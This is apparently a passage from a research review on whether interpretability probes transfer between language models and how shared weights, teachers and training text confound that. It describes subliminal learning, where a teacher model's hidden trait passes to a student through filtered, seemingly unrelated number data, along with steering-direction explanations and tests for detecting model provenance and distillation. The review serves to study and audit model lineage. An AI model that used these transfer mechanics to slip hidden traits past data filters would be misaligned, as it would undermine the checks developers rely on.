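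The study also amplified heads with high Truth Scores to test their function within families. Amplifying LLaVA-1.5's heads according to Vicuna's scores reduced the share of objects it wrongly mentioned in image captions from 7.0 to 5.4 percent, a larger improvement than with LLaVA's own scores. Using scores from Llama-2-7B, Vicuna's base model, raised Vicuna's accuracy at recognising false answers from 38.9 to 48.5 percent, which is still no better than guessing between two options. The caption result is therefore better evidence that probe results from an ancestor can help improve its descendant. The researchers did not try scores from an unrelated family, so the experiment can't show whether this benefit requires shared weights.

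### How a trait passes through unrelated data

A teacher model can pass a trait to a student through training text that seems unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. In one experiment, they told a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student on the numbers, and the student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect was strong when teacher and student started from the same model and largely absent when they did not.

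Cloud and colleagues explained this with an argument about gradients, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. A simple version assumes that the student learns to match the teacher's output scores by reducing the squared error. Let both start from weights θ₀, and let the teacher acquire its trait through a small change Δ. If J describes how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs shift by about JΔ. The student's first step, with learning rate η, is

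s = ηJᵀJΔ, and therefore Δ·s = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step never points against the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired the trait by gradient descent, the student's step also reduces the loss used in that training, or at worst leaves it unchanged. This holds only for small steps and doesn't determine how strong the effect will be.

A small network shows why the shared start matters. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of two features, and training changes only the two weights. A number prompt has features (1, 1) and an animal prompt has features (0, 1), and the output on the animal prompt is the model's owl score. Training the teacher to favor owls raises its second weight by 1, which also raises its output on the number prompt by 1. If a student with the same features is trained to match that number output, a step with learning rate η changes its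 weights by η(1, 1), and its owl score rises by η. If another student's features for the number prompt are instead (1, −1), training it to match the same output changes its weights by η(1, −1), and its owl score falls by η.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a direction in the hidden state, which is what a linear probe reads. They computed the direction by subtracting the teacher's average hidden state under a neutral prompt from its average under the trait prompt. Fine-tuning shifted the student's hidden states in a closely aligned direction. Removing the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the transfer, and undoing the shift in the student removed more than half of the trait. A student with the same base model as its teacher can therefore inherit a direction in raw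 coordinates without seeing the teacher's hidden states.

The number sequences seem to carry model-specific side effects of that direction. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo-3-7B with its own direction for a trait, the model became worse at predicting numbers that Qwen2.5-7B had written under the same trait. They conclude that subliminal learning does not work between different models.

Later experiments show that it can, but usually much more weakly. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned small students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal, and varied what the teacher and student had in common. The table shows how many students favoured the animal more than every control student did, and the median gain in probability among those students.

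| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: the same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights but not corpus | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: corpus but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
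| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

"Starting weights" here means the random weights before any pretraining. Sharing them noticeably improved transfer between the two Pythia models, even though they were then trained entirely separately, but made no clear difference in OLMo. Transfer beat chance in every condition, so none of these links is necessary for it, but it was by far the strongest between copies of the same trained model. The two models described as having different architectures are both transformers with similar tokenizers, so we can't tell from them whether probes would transfer to a state-space model.

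A larger experiment found a similar gap. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), students were trained on one million number sequences generated by a Qwen2.5-7B model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student then named the cat in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent, up from none. Abilities may not transfer between model families at all. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen3.6 student improved by 16.8 percentage points at counting letters after training on a more capable Qwen3.6 teacher's answers to general instructions. A Nemotron-3 student scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for its control.

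Researchers dispute how robust the effect is, even within one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by training small additions to its weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4 percent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without a system prompt, close to the original 8.9 percent. Tang and colleagues, however, did obtain the effect when training all the weights of Pythia-160M. Subliminal learning therefore shows that filtering the text doesn't rule out an influence from the teacher, but it doesn't show that this influence is large in ordinary training.

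### Two students of the same teacher

Two models that share a teacher but not a starting point can inherit a common geometry from the teacher's ordinary outputs. However, the gradient argument gives no reason to expect that they will share raw coordinates, or that a hidden trait of the teacher will change both students in the same way.

Suppose a transformer and a Mamba model both learn to reproduce one teacher's scores for every possible next token. Let h₁ and h₂ be their last hidden states for a text, written as rows, and let U₁ and U₂ be the matrices that turn them into scores. Then h₁U₁ = h₂U₂ for every text, and if the rows of U₂ are linearly independent,

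h₂ = h₁U₁U₂ᵀ(U₂U₂ᵀ)⁻¹.

The expression after h₁ is the same for all texts, so it is a linear alignment map. Any linear probe on the last hidden state of one student could work on the other after this mapping, even though their architectures and starting weights differ. Real students match their teacher only approximately, and the argument does not cover earlier layers. But it shows why, if a transformer and a Mamba model had learned from the same teacher, a successful transfer between them would be poor evidence of substrate independence.

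Two models that learned the true probabilities of human text without a teacher would have the same linear relation. A tester can tell the cases apart by looking at texts that the teacher misjudges. If the students share the teacher's mistakes, and equally able models trained without that teacher do not, the teacher is the likely source.

Some developers also train students on a teacher's hidden states, which can shape the geometry more directly. Shang and colleagues took an image model that had been trained separately from its teacher and trained it to copy either the teacher's vectors or only the similarities between inputs. Copying the similarities raised displacement similarity in the deep layers from 0.48 to 0.74 and left pointwise similarity almost unchanged. If two students each had a similarity of 0.74 to the teacher and differed from it in unrelated ways, their similarity to each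 other would be about 0.74², or 0.55, compared with 0.23 before this training. Language models may behave differently, but a shared teacher could in principle produce much of the agreement that a probe needs.

Text from a common teacher carries less information, because it shows the teacher's choices but not the probabilities behind them. It can still pass on more than its explicit content. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers a teacher had generated with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer between copies of a Pythia model, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Any student can learn these frequencies from the text, so this part of the signal does not depend on shared weights. Prose has many more such regularities, and earlier experiments reviewed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that traits pass between model families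 more readily through prose than through numbers.

The teacher's full probabilities can reveal a trait that the text never mentions. When Tang and colleagues trained students on these probabilities, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. When they used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names from the training objective, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. Much of the influence between different models therefore came from the probabilities of animal words, which the text filter had missed.

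### Overlapping web text

Two models trained on the same text learn the same facts, associations and popular errors. This does not necessarily give them the same raw coordinates, as McCann's nine Pythia models showed. Overlapping text would therefore help a probe transfer through an alignment map or anchors. The same result would be expected if models converge on a common structure in language.

Overlapping training text is the hardest form of shared ancestry to rule out. A tester can check for copied weights by inspecting the models, and a developer can state whether a model was distilled from another. But few developers publish their training text, and removing exact duplicates from two corpora would not make them independent, because web pages quote, paraphrase and translate one another. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that current large models cannot have completely independent training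 data, and note that Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping collections of web pages, code, books and Wikipedia.

They nevertheless give three reasons to think that shared data does not explain all the similarity they measured in 44 models. The strongest is that language models also resemble image models, with an average displacement similarity of 0.31 for photographs and their captions. The result for Llama-3-8B was almost the same with an image model that had not trained on captions as with one that had, so shared sentences cannot explain the resemblance. However, pairs of language models had an average similarity of 0.73, and the difference could come from shared text, similar architectures or reading the same kind of input.

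Their second reason is that similarity persists between models with very different training sets. For example, Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Bloomz-560M scored 0.61. This limits the role of identical data, but different training sets can still share pages. Their third reason is that untrained networks scored near zero, which makes architecture alone an unlikely explanation but provides no evidence about data.

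The best test would be to train models on corpora with known amounts of overlap and see whether transfer rises with the overlap. With models that are already trained, researchers can test whether probes transfer for properties that depend on particular documents, such as an error on one widely copied page. Transfer of such a probe points to shared text. Transfer of a sentiment probe is less informative because every large corpus contains sentiment, so the probe could transfer with or without shared text.

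### Tokenizers and post-training data

A shared tokenizer makes two models' hidden states easier to compare because their tokens match one to one, though it does not give the models the same coordinates. A probe may transfer partly because both models mark the same word boundaries. Researchers could measure this advantage by retraining one model with a different tokenizer.

A student model can match a teacher's probabilities most simply when both have the same vocabulary. For models from different families, Tang and colleagues used only the token IDs on which the two tokenizers agreed. A shared tokenizer is therefore also a reason to ask whether one model learned from the other's probabilities.

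Post-training data matters most for the properties it teaches. If two developers use the same examples of refused requests, both models may learn to group those requests together, and a harmfulness probe could transfer between them as a result. A tester can repeat the transfer on the base models, before post-training. If the probe works equally well there, the shared examples are not needed to explain the transfer. The test should also vary the system prompt, because the student models in the study by Nief and colleagues showed their new preference mainly under the one used in their training.

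### Ancestry in the test material

Researchers often use a language model to write the texts that define a property, and those texts can carry that model's writing habits into every model that processes them. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested for this while replicating work on emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. They then ran both sets of stories through both models.

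For each model and set of stories, they calculated one average hidden state per emotion and removed the directions that also varied in neutral stories. They then found the two directions along which the emotions differed most. They compared the first with human ratings of valence, meaning how pleasant an emotion is, and the second with ratings of arousal, meaning how intense or activated it is. These are the highest correlations across layers:

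| Model reading the stories | Valence, Apertus stories | Valence, Gemma stories | Arousal, Apertus stories | Arousal, Gemma stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.41 |

Valence appeared whichever model wrote the stories, but arousal depended on which model wrote them. With 171 emotions, unrelated ratings would give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.08, and picking the best of 31 or 40 layers makes larger correlations likely by chance. The arousal results on Apertus's stories are therefore barely distinguishable from chance. A researcher who had only Apertus's stories might have concluded that neither model arranges emotions by arousal, while a researcher who had only Gemma's would have concluded that both do.

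Both models did better on Gemma's stories, so an advantage on a model's own writing cannot explain the difference. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and physical signs of emotion, though they did not analyse the content. The experiment did not transfer probes between models, but the same problem would affect a transferred probe. If one author wrote all the texts and used stock phrases for fear, a fear probe could transfer between any two models that recognise those phrases. Testers should train the probe on one author's texts and test it on another's, preferably including some human-written texts.

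The model that labels the data can also share ancestry with the models being probed. Llama-Guard-3-8B, the labeller in Bakker and Louizos's safety tests, is a fine-tuned Llama model. A probe trained to reproduce its labels might fit Llama models better than others, even if all the models represented harmfulness in the same way. Repeating the tests with labels from people or an unrelated classifier would check for this.

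### Can shared data be separated from a shared world?

Shang and colleagues hold that separating shared data from shared structure in the world is difficult at scale and remains an open question. A sceptic may go further and object that the attempt is hopeless, because text describes the world, and so any two good corpora will agree on a great deal even if they have no document in common. Removing everything they share would also remove much of their information about the world.

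The objection is right about most pairs of finished models. If two models have learned from unknown mixtures of the same web, no similarity score between them can reveal whether they agree because they read the same page or because they read two pages about the same fact. It fails as a claim about what is possible in principle, because an experimenter can choose the documents and the facts. There are three possible arrangements:

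- Both models read the same documents, and therefore the same facts.
- They read separately written documents about the same facts.
- They read separately written documents about different facts, for example about two invented countries.

If transfer is better in the first arrangement than in the second, the particular documents matter. If it is better in the second than in the third, the facts matter. Any transfer in the third must come from something else, such as the common structure of language or the models' design. A general truth probe might well transfer even there, because both sets of documents would still distinguish assertions from denials.

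Separate authors also share a language and many human habits of thought, so even the second arrangement does not isolate the effect of the world. The similarity between image and language models helps isolate it, though people also chose what to photograph. Widespread misconceptions offer another check, because what people often write about them is false. If a transferred truth probe rates a popular myth as true in both models, the similarity it detects reflects what people write rather than what is true.

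## How to find out whether two models are related

To judge which kind of shared ancestry could explain a transfer result, a tester has to find out how both models were made. The first source is the developers' documentation, but it often leaves out teacher models and training text. Statistical tests can fill some of the gaps. They are very good at detecting shared weights, fairly good at picking a teacher model from a list of candidates, and poor at measuring how much training text two models share.

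### What developers disclose

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases from 17 families. It used 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers on openness. The 27 releases that made little more than the weights public scored 1 to 10, and the 14 that also made their data and code public scored 14 to 18.

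Of those 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the corpus, but only one adequately listed its main public datasets, and none gave enough detail for an outsider to reproduce the corpus. Mistral-7B scored one point, which must be for describing the stages of training, since all 41 releases met that criterion. Its documents therefore met none of the criteria on training text.

A shared family name is not enough to establish that two models are related. Meta's report on the first Llama lists its data sources and their proportions, but the report on Llama 3.1 has no equivalent breakdown, so readers cannot fully compare the two models' training data from the reports.

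The table covers models that recur in transfer studies. A dash means that the audit did not score the model.

| Model | Score out of 24 | Known links to other models | Can outsiders reconstruct the training text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | Parent of Llama-3.2-3B | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | – | Meta pruned it from Llama-3.1-8B | No |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Teachers undisclosed; StripedHyena-Nous-7B reuses some of its weights | No |
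| Qwen2.5 | 3 | A Qwen2.5 model rewrote code for OLMo 3 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | Learned from larger Qwen3 models | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5 | Learned from a larger model | No |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4 | Learned from a larger model | No |
| OLMo 3 | 17 | Trained partly on text from Qwen and OpenAI models | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | Undisclosed | No |
| Pythia | 17 | None known | Yes: the Pile |
| Mamba | – | None known | Yes: the Pile or SlimPajama, depending on the version |

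Even a well-documented model can have links to other models that are hard to find. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) describes an AI agent that follows declared dependencies through papers, model cards, datasets and code. Across four releases, the agent verified 350 links in which one model generated, filtered or otherwise processed another's training data, and only 28 in which weights passed from one model to another. For OLMo 3, it found 90 dependencies on models from outside organisations, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B. These counts are lower bounds because the agent can find only documented links.

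Two of the transfer results between families involve models with linked training data. Bakker and Louizos's mathematics group included both Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, and the developers of OLMo 3 used Qwen3 models to produce some of its mathematical training text. Nyoma's best-supported deception result was between Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct processed part of the published data for fine-tuning SmolLM2. The models in each pair are therefore more closely related than their names suggest, though this doesn't prove that shared text caused the transfer.

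According to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), over 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, don't document a parent model, and the platform doesn't verify what the others declare.

### Testing for shared starting weights

Anyone with both models' weights can test whether they are related without relying on documents. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that the two models were trained from separately drawn random weights. The test gives a p-value, the probability of finding at least as much similarity as was observed if the null hypothesis is true.

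Calculating it requires knowing how similar two unrelated models would look. Training many new models would show this, but would be very expensive. Zhu and colleagues instead use a symmetry in the feed-forward blocks. Shuffling a block's hidden units, and rearranging the connecting weights to match, doesn't change the function it computes. Random initialization was just as likely to produce the shuffled version, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike. The shuffled copy is therefore exchangeable with the original, meaning that the training run was equally likely to produce either one.

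The test then has three steps:

1. Measure how similar model A's weights are to model B's, position by position.
2. Shuffle A's hidden units T times and measure how similar each copy is to B.
3. Calculate p = (1 + the number of copies at least as similar to B as A is) / (T + 1).

If the models are unrelated, A is equally likely to have any rank among its shuffled copies. If B is a fine-tuned version of A, unit 17 in A still resembles unit 17 in B, so A matches B more closely than the shuffled copies do. The p-value is exact whatever text the models were trained on, because the argument depends only on the order of the units.

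With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in model A with a similar unit in model B and checks how closely the pairing follows the original order. With ten units, unrelated models would reproduce that order exactly about once in 3.6 million tries. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the evidence from all layers.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. For every related pair, the faster version gave a p-value too small for the computer to represent, even though one of the descendants had been trained on another 750 billion tokens starting from its parent's weights. When they compared Llama 2 with four unrelated models, the p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.88.

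Comparing outputs was less reliable. CodeLlama descends from Llama 2 and Amber does not, but Amber's next-token probabilities were closer to Llama 2's than CodeLlama's were.

### Disguised weights and different architectures

Someone who copies a model can defeat this test by shuffling the model's hidden units, which destroys the order the test depends on. The test also works only on two models of the same shape, which rules out most comparisons between architectures.

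Zhu and colleagues designed a second test for these cases. Many feed-forward blocks compute two values for each hidden unit, called the gate and the up-projection, and multiply them. Shuffling the gates breaks the block unless the up-projections are shuffled in the same way. The test runs the same text through both models and matches their units twice, once by gate activations and once by up-projection activations. The two matchings recover the same shuffle if the models share weights and are unrelated otherwise.

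The resulting score behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of unrelated models, though it is not an exact one. It still detected shared ancestry after Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of a model's 32 feed-forward blocks with a newly trained imitation. For models without gates, they first train a gated block to imitate the original. This method correctly separated relatives of GPT-2 from unrelated models.

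When applied to individual blocks, the test also traced layers of Llama-3.2-3B to particular layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which agrees with Meta's statement that it pruned the smaller model from the larger one. The trivia transfer that failed in Bakker and Louizos's experiments was therefore between a model and one derived from it.

A separate comparison of individual weight matrices found that StripedHyena-Nous-7B, a hybrid rather than a standard transformer, shares its embedding layer and some attention weights with Mistral-7B. Models with different architectures can therefore share weights, and a probe that transferred between two such models would be poor evidence of substrate independence.

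It is less clear whether the second test would work on Mamba, because the imitation block processes each token separately and so could not reproduce the effect of a Mamba layer's running state.

### The trace left by the order of training

Someone who can query a model but not inspect its weights may still be able to trace its origin. Language models retain recent training text better than earlier text, so a finished model contains faint evidence of the order of its training documents. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test based on this evidence.

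The tester samples texts from model A's training data and records their order in training. The tester then computes the log-probability that model B assigns to each text and correlates these values with that order. If B descends from A, it should assign slightly higher probabilities to later texts. A's developer shuffled the texts at random, so their order is independent of the probabilities assigned by any model with no connection to A's training run. The p-value is therefore exact regardless of either model's training data. Some texts are easier to predict than others, so subtracting an unrelated reference model's log-probabilities reduces the noise.

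The correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1, but they can be detected because the samples can be very large. With a million texts, chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested over 40 fine-tuned descendants of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six.

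They also found what looks like an error in Pythia's documentation. Pythia-2.8b-deduped is supposed to have been trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but the probabilities it assigns to text correlate with the training order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). If so, anyone who used this model and its non-deduplicated counterpart to test the effect of different training text would have been wrong about the corpus.

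The test requires A's training data in its original order, and either B's probabilities or repeated answers from B to estimate them. A tester who has only text that B wrote needs several hundred thousand tokens of it, or must retrain copies of A on reshuffled data (Kuditipudi et al.). Few developers publish the order of their data, so outsiders can test whether a model descends from Pythia or OLMo, but not whether it descends from Llama or Qwen. Developers could run the test themselves, or release the order of a harmless subset such as Wikipedia articles.

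Two models can test positive without sharing weights. Pythia models of different sizes started from different weights but were trained on the same text in the same order, so the test would probably be positive for them.

### What an independent start leaves open

Zhu and colleagues call two models independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

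They demonstrated the first case with two OLMo models trained on the same corpus from different random weights and in different orders. At four points in training, their tests gave values between 0.03 and 0.93, as expected for unrelated models. The palimpsestic test also misses this case, because two models trained on one corpus in separately shuffled orders show almost no correlation. Two models can therefore appear unrelated on both tests and still share a teacher or all of their training text.

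### Detecting a teacher

A natural way to look for a teacher is to check which candidate's answers the student finds most probable. This often fails, because some models write text that is easy for any model to predict. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, correct for this with an earlier checkpoint from the student's own lineage. A candidate's score is

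score = loss under the earlier checkpoint − loss under the student,

averaged over the candidate's answers, where the loss measures how poorly a model predicts them. Suppose candidate A's answers have a loss of 1.2 before the suspected distillation and 0.9 after it, while candidate B's go from 0.8 to 0.7. The student predicts B's answers better, but it has moved further towards A, so A is the likelier teacher.

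Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models (the students) on answers from three known teachers. Their score identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students they kept. Comparing probabilities without the earlier checkpoint failed for every student of Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B. The method also identified DeepSeek-R1, from ten candidates, as the teacher of seven public models known to have learned from it.

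It is harder to tell whether any of the candidates was the model's teacher. Rawat and colleagues decide that one was if the gap between the top two scores exceeds a threshold. They were right 83 percent of the time when they set the threshold using other students of the same teacher, but only 61 percent of the time for a new teacher, where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

Identification also failed when they used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious limit because several commercial models do not show their full reasoning. The method also assumes a single teacher in the last stage of training.

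The ancestry of GPT-OSS-20B is still unknown. No suitable earlier checkpoint exists, so Rawat and colleagues used the much older GPT-2 XL instead. DeepSeek-R1 and an early version of the Qwen model QwQ-32B ranked highest, but both may have learned from OpenAI's o1. Rawat and colleagues call the conclusion highly uncertain.

A developer can make a model's students easier to identify by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, to the model's text before they train on it. *Watermark Basins* (2026) reports a detector that caught 96 to 100 percent of students from each of four teachers at a significance threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.001, it caught 45 percent of students in a test with 24 student architectures. Watermarking could help in new experiments, but it cannot reveal a past teacher that had no watermark.

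### Estimating shared text

If both models' training corpora are public, a tester can measure their overlap directly. The standard tool is MinHash, which reduces each document to a short list of numbers so that near-duplicates get similar lists. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) compares web corpora in several languages and reports that FineWeb-2 and HPLT 2.0, which come from separate teams, share 9.19 billion tokens of Turkish. In Arabic, C4 and CulturaX share 9.16 billion tokens, while ArabicWeb24 and CulturaX share only 0.41 billion. Testers should report the overlap as a share of each corpus, because the same number of tokens can be most of a small corpus and very little of a large one.

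When training corpora are undisclosed, the only evidence is how the models behave. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models 250 short prompts and took each model's 20 most likely next tokens near the last layer. To compare two models, they divided the number of tokens the two lists shared by the number of distinct tokens in both lists combined. If two lists of 20 share ten tokens, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. They then subtracted the score for mismatched prompts to remove the effect of tokens that are common everywhere.

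| Relation between the models | Pairs | Average corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Same training text, separate weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 3 | 0.33 |
| Same lineage, different size | 36 | 0.28 |
| Same developer, next generation | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Training on the same text made models as similar as sharing weights did, even across architectures. In a second comparison, which used the models' final outputs, RWKV-4-Pile, a recurrent model trained on the Pile, scored 0.43 with Pythia models. Pythia models scored the same with one another, while unrelated pairs scored 0.15. Two Pythia models already scored 0.25 after 0.7 percent of their training. At that point, the right answer to factual prompts was among their top 20 tokens only 2 percent of the time, so shared knowledge of the facts can hardly explain their similarity.

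The scores for different relationships overlap, so Wu and colleagues offer them as reference ranges, not as proof of how any single pair is related. A high score does not distinguish shared training text from shared weights. Nor does a low score prove that two models were trained on separate text, because many of the 418 pairs without a documented relationship were probably trained on some of the same web pages. Other fingerprints have similar limits. The one in *One Token Is Enough* (2026) assigned 59.5 percent of models to their documented family, compared with 18.4 percent by chance.

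### A label for each pair

A tester can summarise all this evidence by attaching a label to every pair of models in a transfer experiment.

| Label | What justifies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | A documented parent or a positive weight test | Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B |
| Same teacher | Documents, or a detector that names one teacher for both | DeepSeek-R1's Qwen and Llama students |
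| Same corpus | Published training data | Pythia and RWKV-4-Pile |
| Overlapping corpus | A measured overlap, or no evidence that the corpora are separate | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B |
| Disjoint corpus | Both corpora open to inspection, with no shared or near-duplicate documents | None in the table of models |

"Same teacher" should also cover pairs in which one model taught the other. Several labels can apply to one pair, and the tester should list them all, because ruling out one link doesn't rule out the others. For example, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) compared how language models arrange truth directions for different kinds of facts. Vicidomini predicted that shared distillation would explain why the arrangements agree, but two models trained without a teacher ranked above both distilled families. This is evidence against a teacher as the cause, but all the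 models could still have learned the arrangement from overlapping text.

Each label also needs a note on whether it is documented, tested or presumed. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-4B would get "same teacher, documented", because larger Qwen3 models supplied training material for both, and "overlapping corpus, presumed". The second label should be the default when there is no evidence about the training text. "Disjoint corpus" should never be presumed, because none of these tests can establish it for two finished models whose training text is secret.

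## Changing the architecture while holding the training text fixed

Researchers can rarely show that two finished models were trained on separate text, but some pairs are known to have been trained on the same text. Pythia and the original Mamba models were both trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and use the same tokenizer. Differences between them therefore cannot be due to different training text, and comparing them shows how much the architecture matters when most of the models' ancestry is the same.

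Comparing architectures trained on the same text requires a seed baseline, because two models with the same architecture still differ if they start from different random weights and see the text in a different order. A transformer and a state-space model differ in these ways too. Suppose two transformers with different seeds score 0.60 on a similarity measure, while a transformer and a state-space model score 0.55. Changing the architecture then lowers the score by only 0.05 beyond the effect of changing the seed.

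### Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M

Wang and colleagues made the clearest comparison of this kind, using Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Both models have hidden states of 768 numbers, but Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24. For every layer of each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features. They ran a million tokens of web text through both models and recorded how strongly each feature activated on each token. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature, at any layer, whose activity correlated most closely with it. They repeated the search in a second Pythia model trained from a different seed and in a second set of autoencoders for the first Pythia model.

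| Compared with Pythia-160M | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | Architecture, seed and autoencoders | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia-160M | Seed and autoencoders | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia-160M | Autoencoders only | 0.81 |

Changing the seed lowered the average by 0.05, and changing the architecture as well lowered it by another 0.02. More than 60 percent of Pythia's features had almost as good a match in Mamba as in the second Pythia. The true effect of architecture may be somewhat larger, because Mamba's 24 layers have twice as many candidate features as Pythia's 12, and the best match tends to score higher when there are more candidates. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same result, with slightly lower correlations, for RWKV-169M, a recurrent model also trained on the Pile.

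A feature in layer l of Pythia usually had its best match around layer 2l of Mamba, at about the same relative depth, which supports pairing layers by relative depth. This correspondence was less exact near the input, where Mamba's first five layers mostly matched Pythia's first two. Simple features seem to occupy a larger share of Mamba's depth than of Pythia's.

The features with correlations near 1 were mostly simple too, typically responding to a single token such as an opening bracket. Both models receive that token at the same places, so two bracket features fire together every time. Features for a broader theme can respond to the same theme but fire on different examples. If two features each fire on 1 percent of tokens and share half of those tokens, their correlation is about 0.5. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the complexity of features, and the features it rated simpler had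 higher correlations across architectures and across seeds.

The average of 0.74 is therefore a poor guide to whether a truth or deception probe would transfer. Over 30 percent of Pythia's features had a match above 0.95 in Mamba, but many of these features probably detect single tokens. Even untrained networks might have some single-token features, because different tokens start with different vectors. Repeating the procedure with random weights would show how many of the matches depend on training.

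A similar comparison without a seed baseline is much harder to interpret. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, matched features between Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M. They scored each pair by dividing the number of tokens on which both features fire by the number on which at least one does. They concluded that 99.98 percent of Mamba's features align with Pythia's, because their best matches scored above 0.35. But they set this threshold after seeing the scores, which ranged only from 0.23 to 0.41. Two unrelated features that each fire on half of all tokens would score 0.33, while two that rarely fire would score close to 0, so without a baseline a score of 0.35 could reflect a real match or none.

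Wang and colleagues also examined how the models complete a repeated pattern. When a text contains A followed by B, and later A again, both models tend to predict B. In a transformer, one attention head records at each token which token came before it, and a second head uses that record to find B. Mamba instead combines A and B in a short convolution, which mixes neighbouring tokens, and stores the result in the running state of layer 17. When the researchers replaced that state with the one the model would have had if a different token had appeared in place of B, the model's score for B fell by 8 to 10 points. The two procedures are similar in outline, which is some evidence of shared function, but Wang and colleagues did not move any direction from one model to the other.

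### Why the match could still come from the text

Pythia, its second copy, Mamba and RWKV were all trained on the Pile. Wang and colleagues found that features were highly similar between seeds and only slightly less similar between architectures. This result would be expected if the Pile caused the features to match, if every good model of language had to learn them, or if the layer-by-layer design that the models share favoured them. Attention is unlikely to be the cause of most of the matching features, since Mamba does not use attention, but the experiment cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations.

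*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that transformers trained on the same or similar data, with the same tokenizer, may learn the same patterns and so share a representation space. The match between Pythia and Mamba is consistent with extending this proposal beyond transformers.

Training text alone can make models with different architectures look similar. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained models with four architectures on the same ten billion tokens with the same tokenizer. In each model, the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 varied in cycles of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers found the same cycles when they counted how often each number occurs in the text. All four architectures would therefore look similar on a measure based on these cycles, even if none of them had learned anything about numbers beyond how common they are.

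### Similar neighbourhoods in spaces of different shape

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared larger versions of the same two models, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B. In Pythia, a single direction accounts for a large share of the variation in the hidden states, whereas Mamba's variation is spread much more evenly across directions. The same contrast appeared between Falcon-7B, a transformer, and FalconMamba-7B. In Jamba2, a hybrid, the leading direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed. All of Jamba2's layers learned from the same text, so the contrast probably comes from attention.

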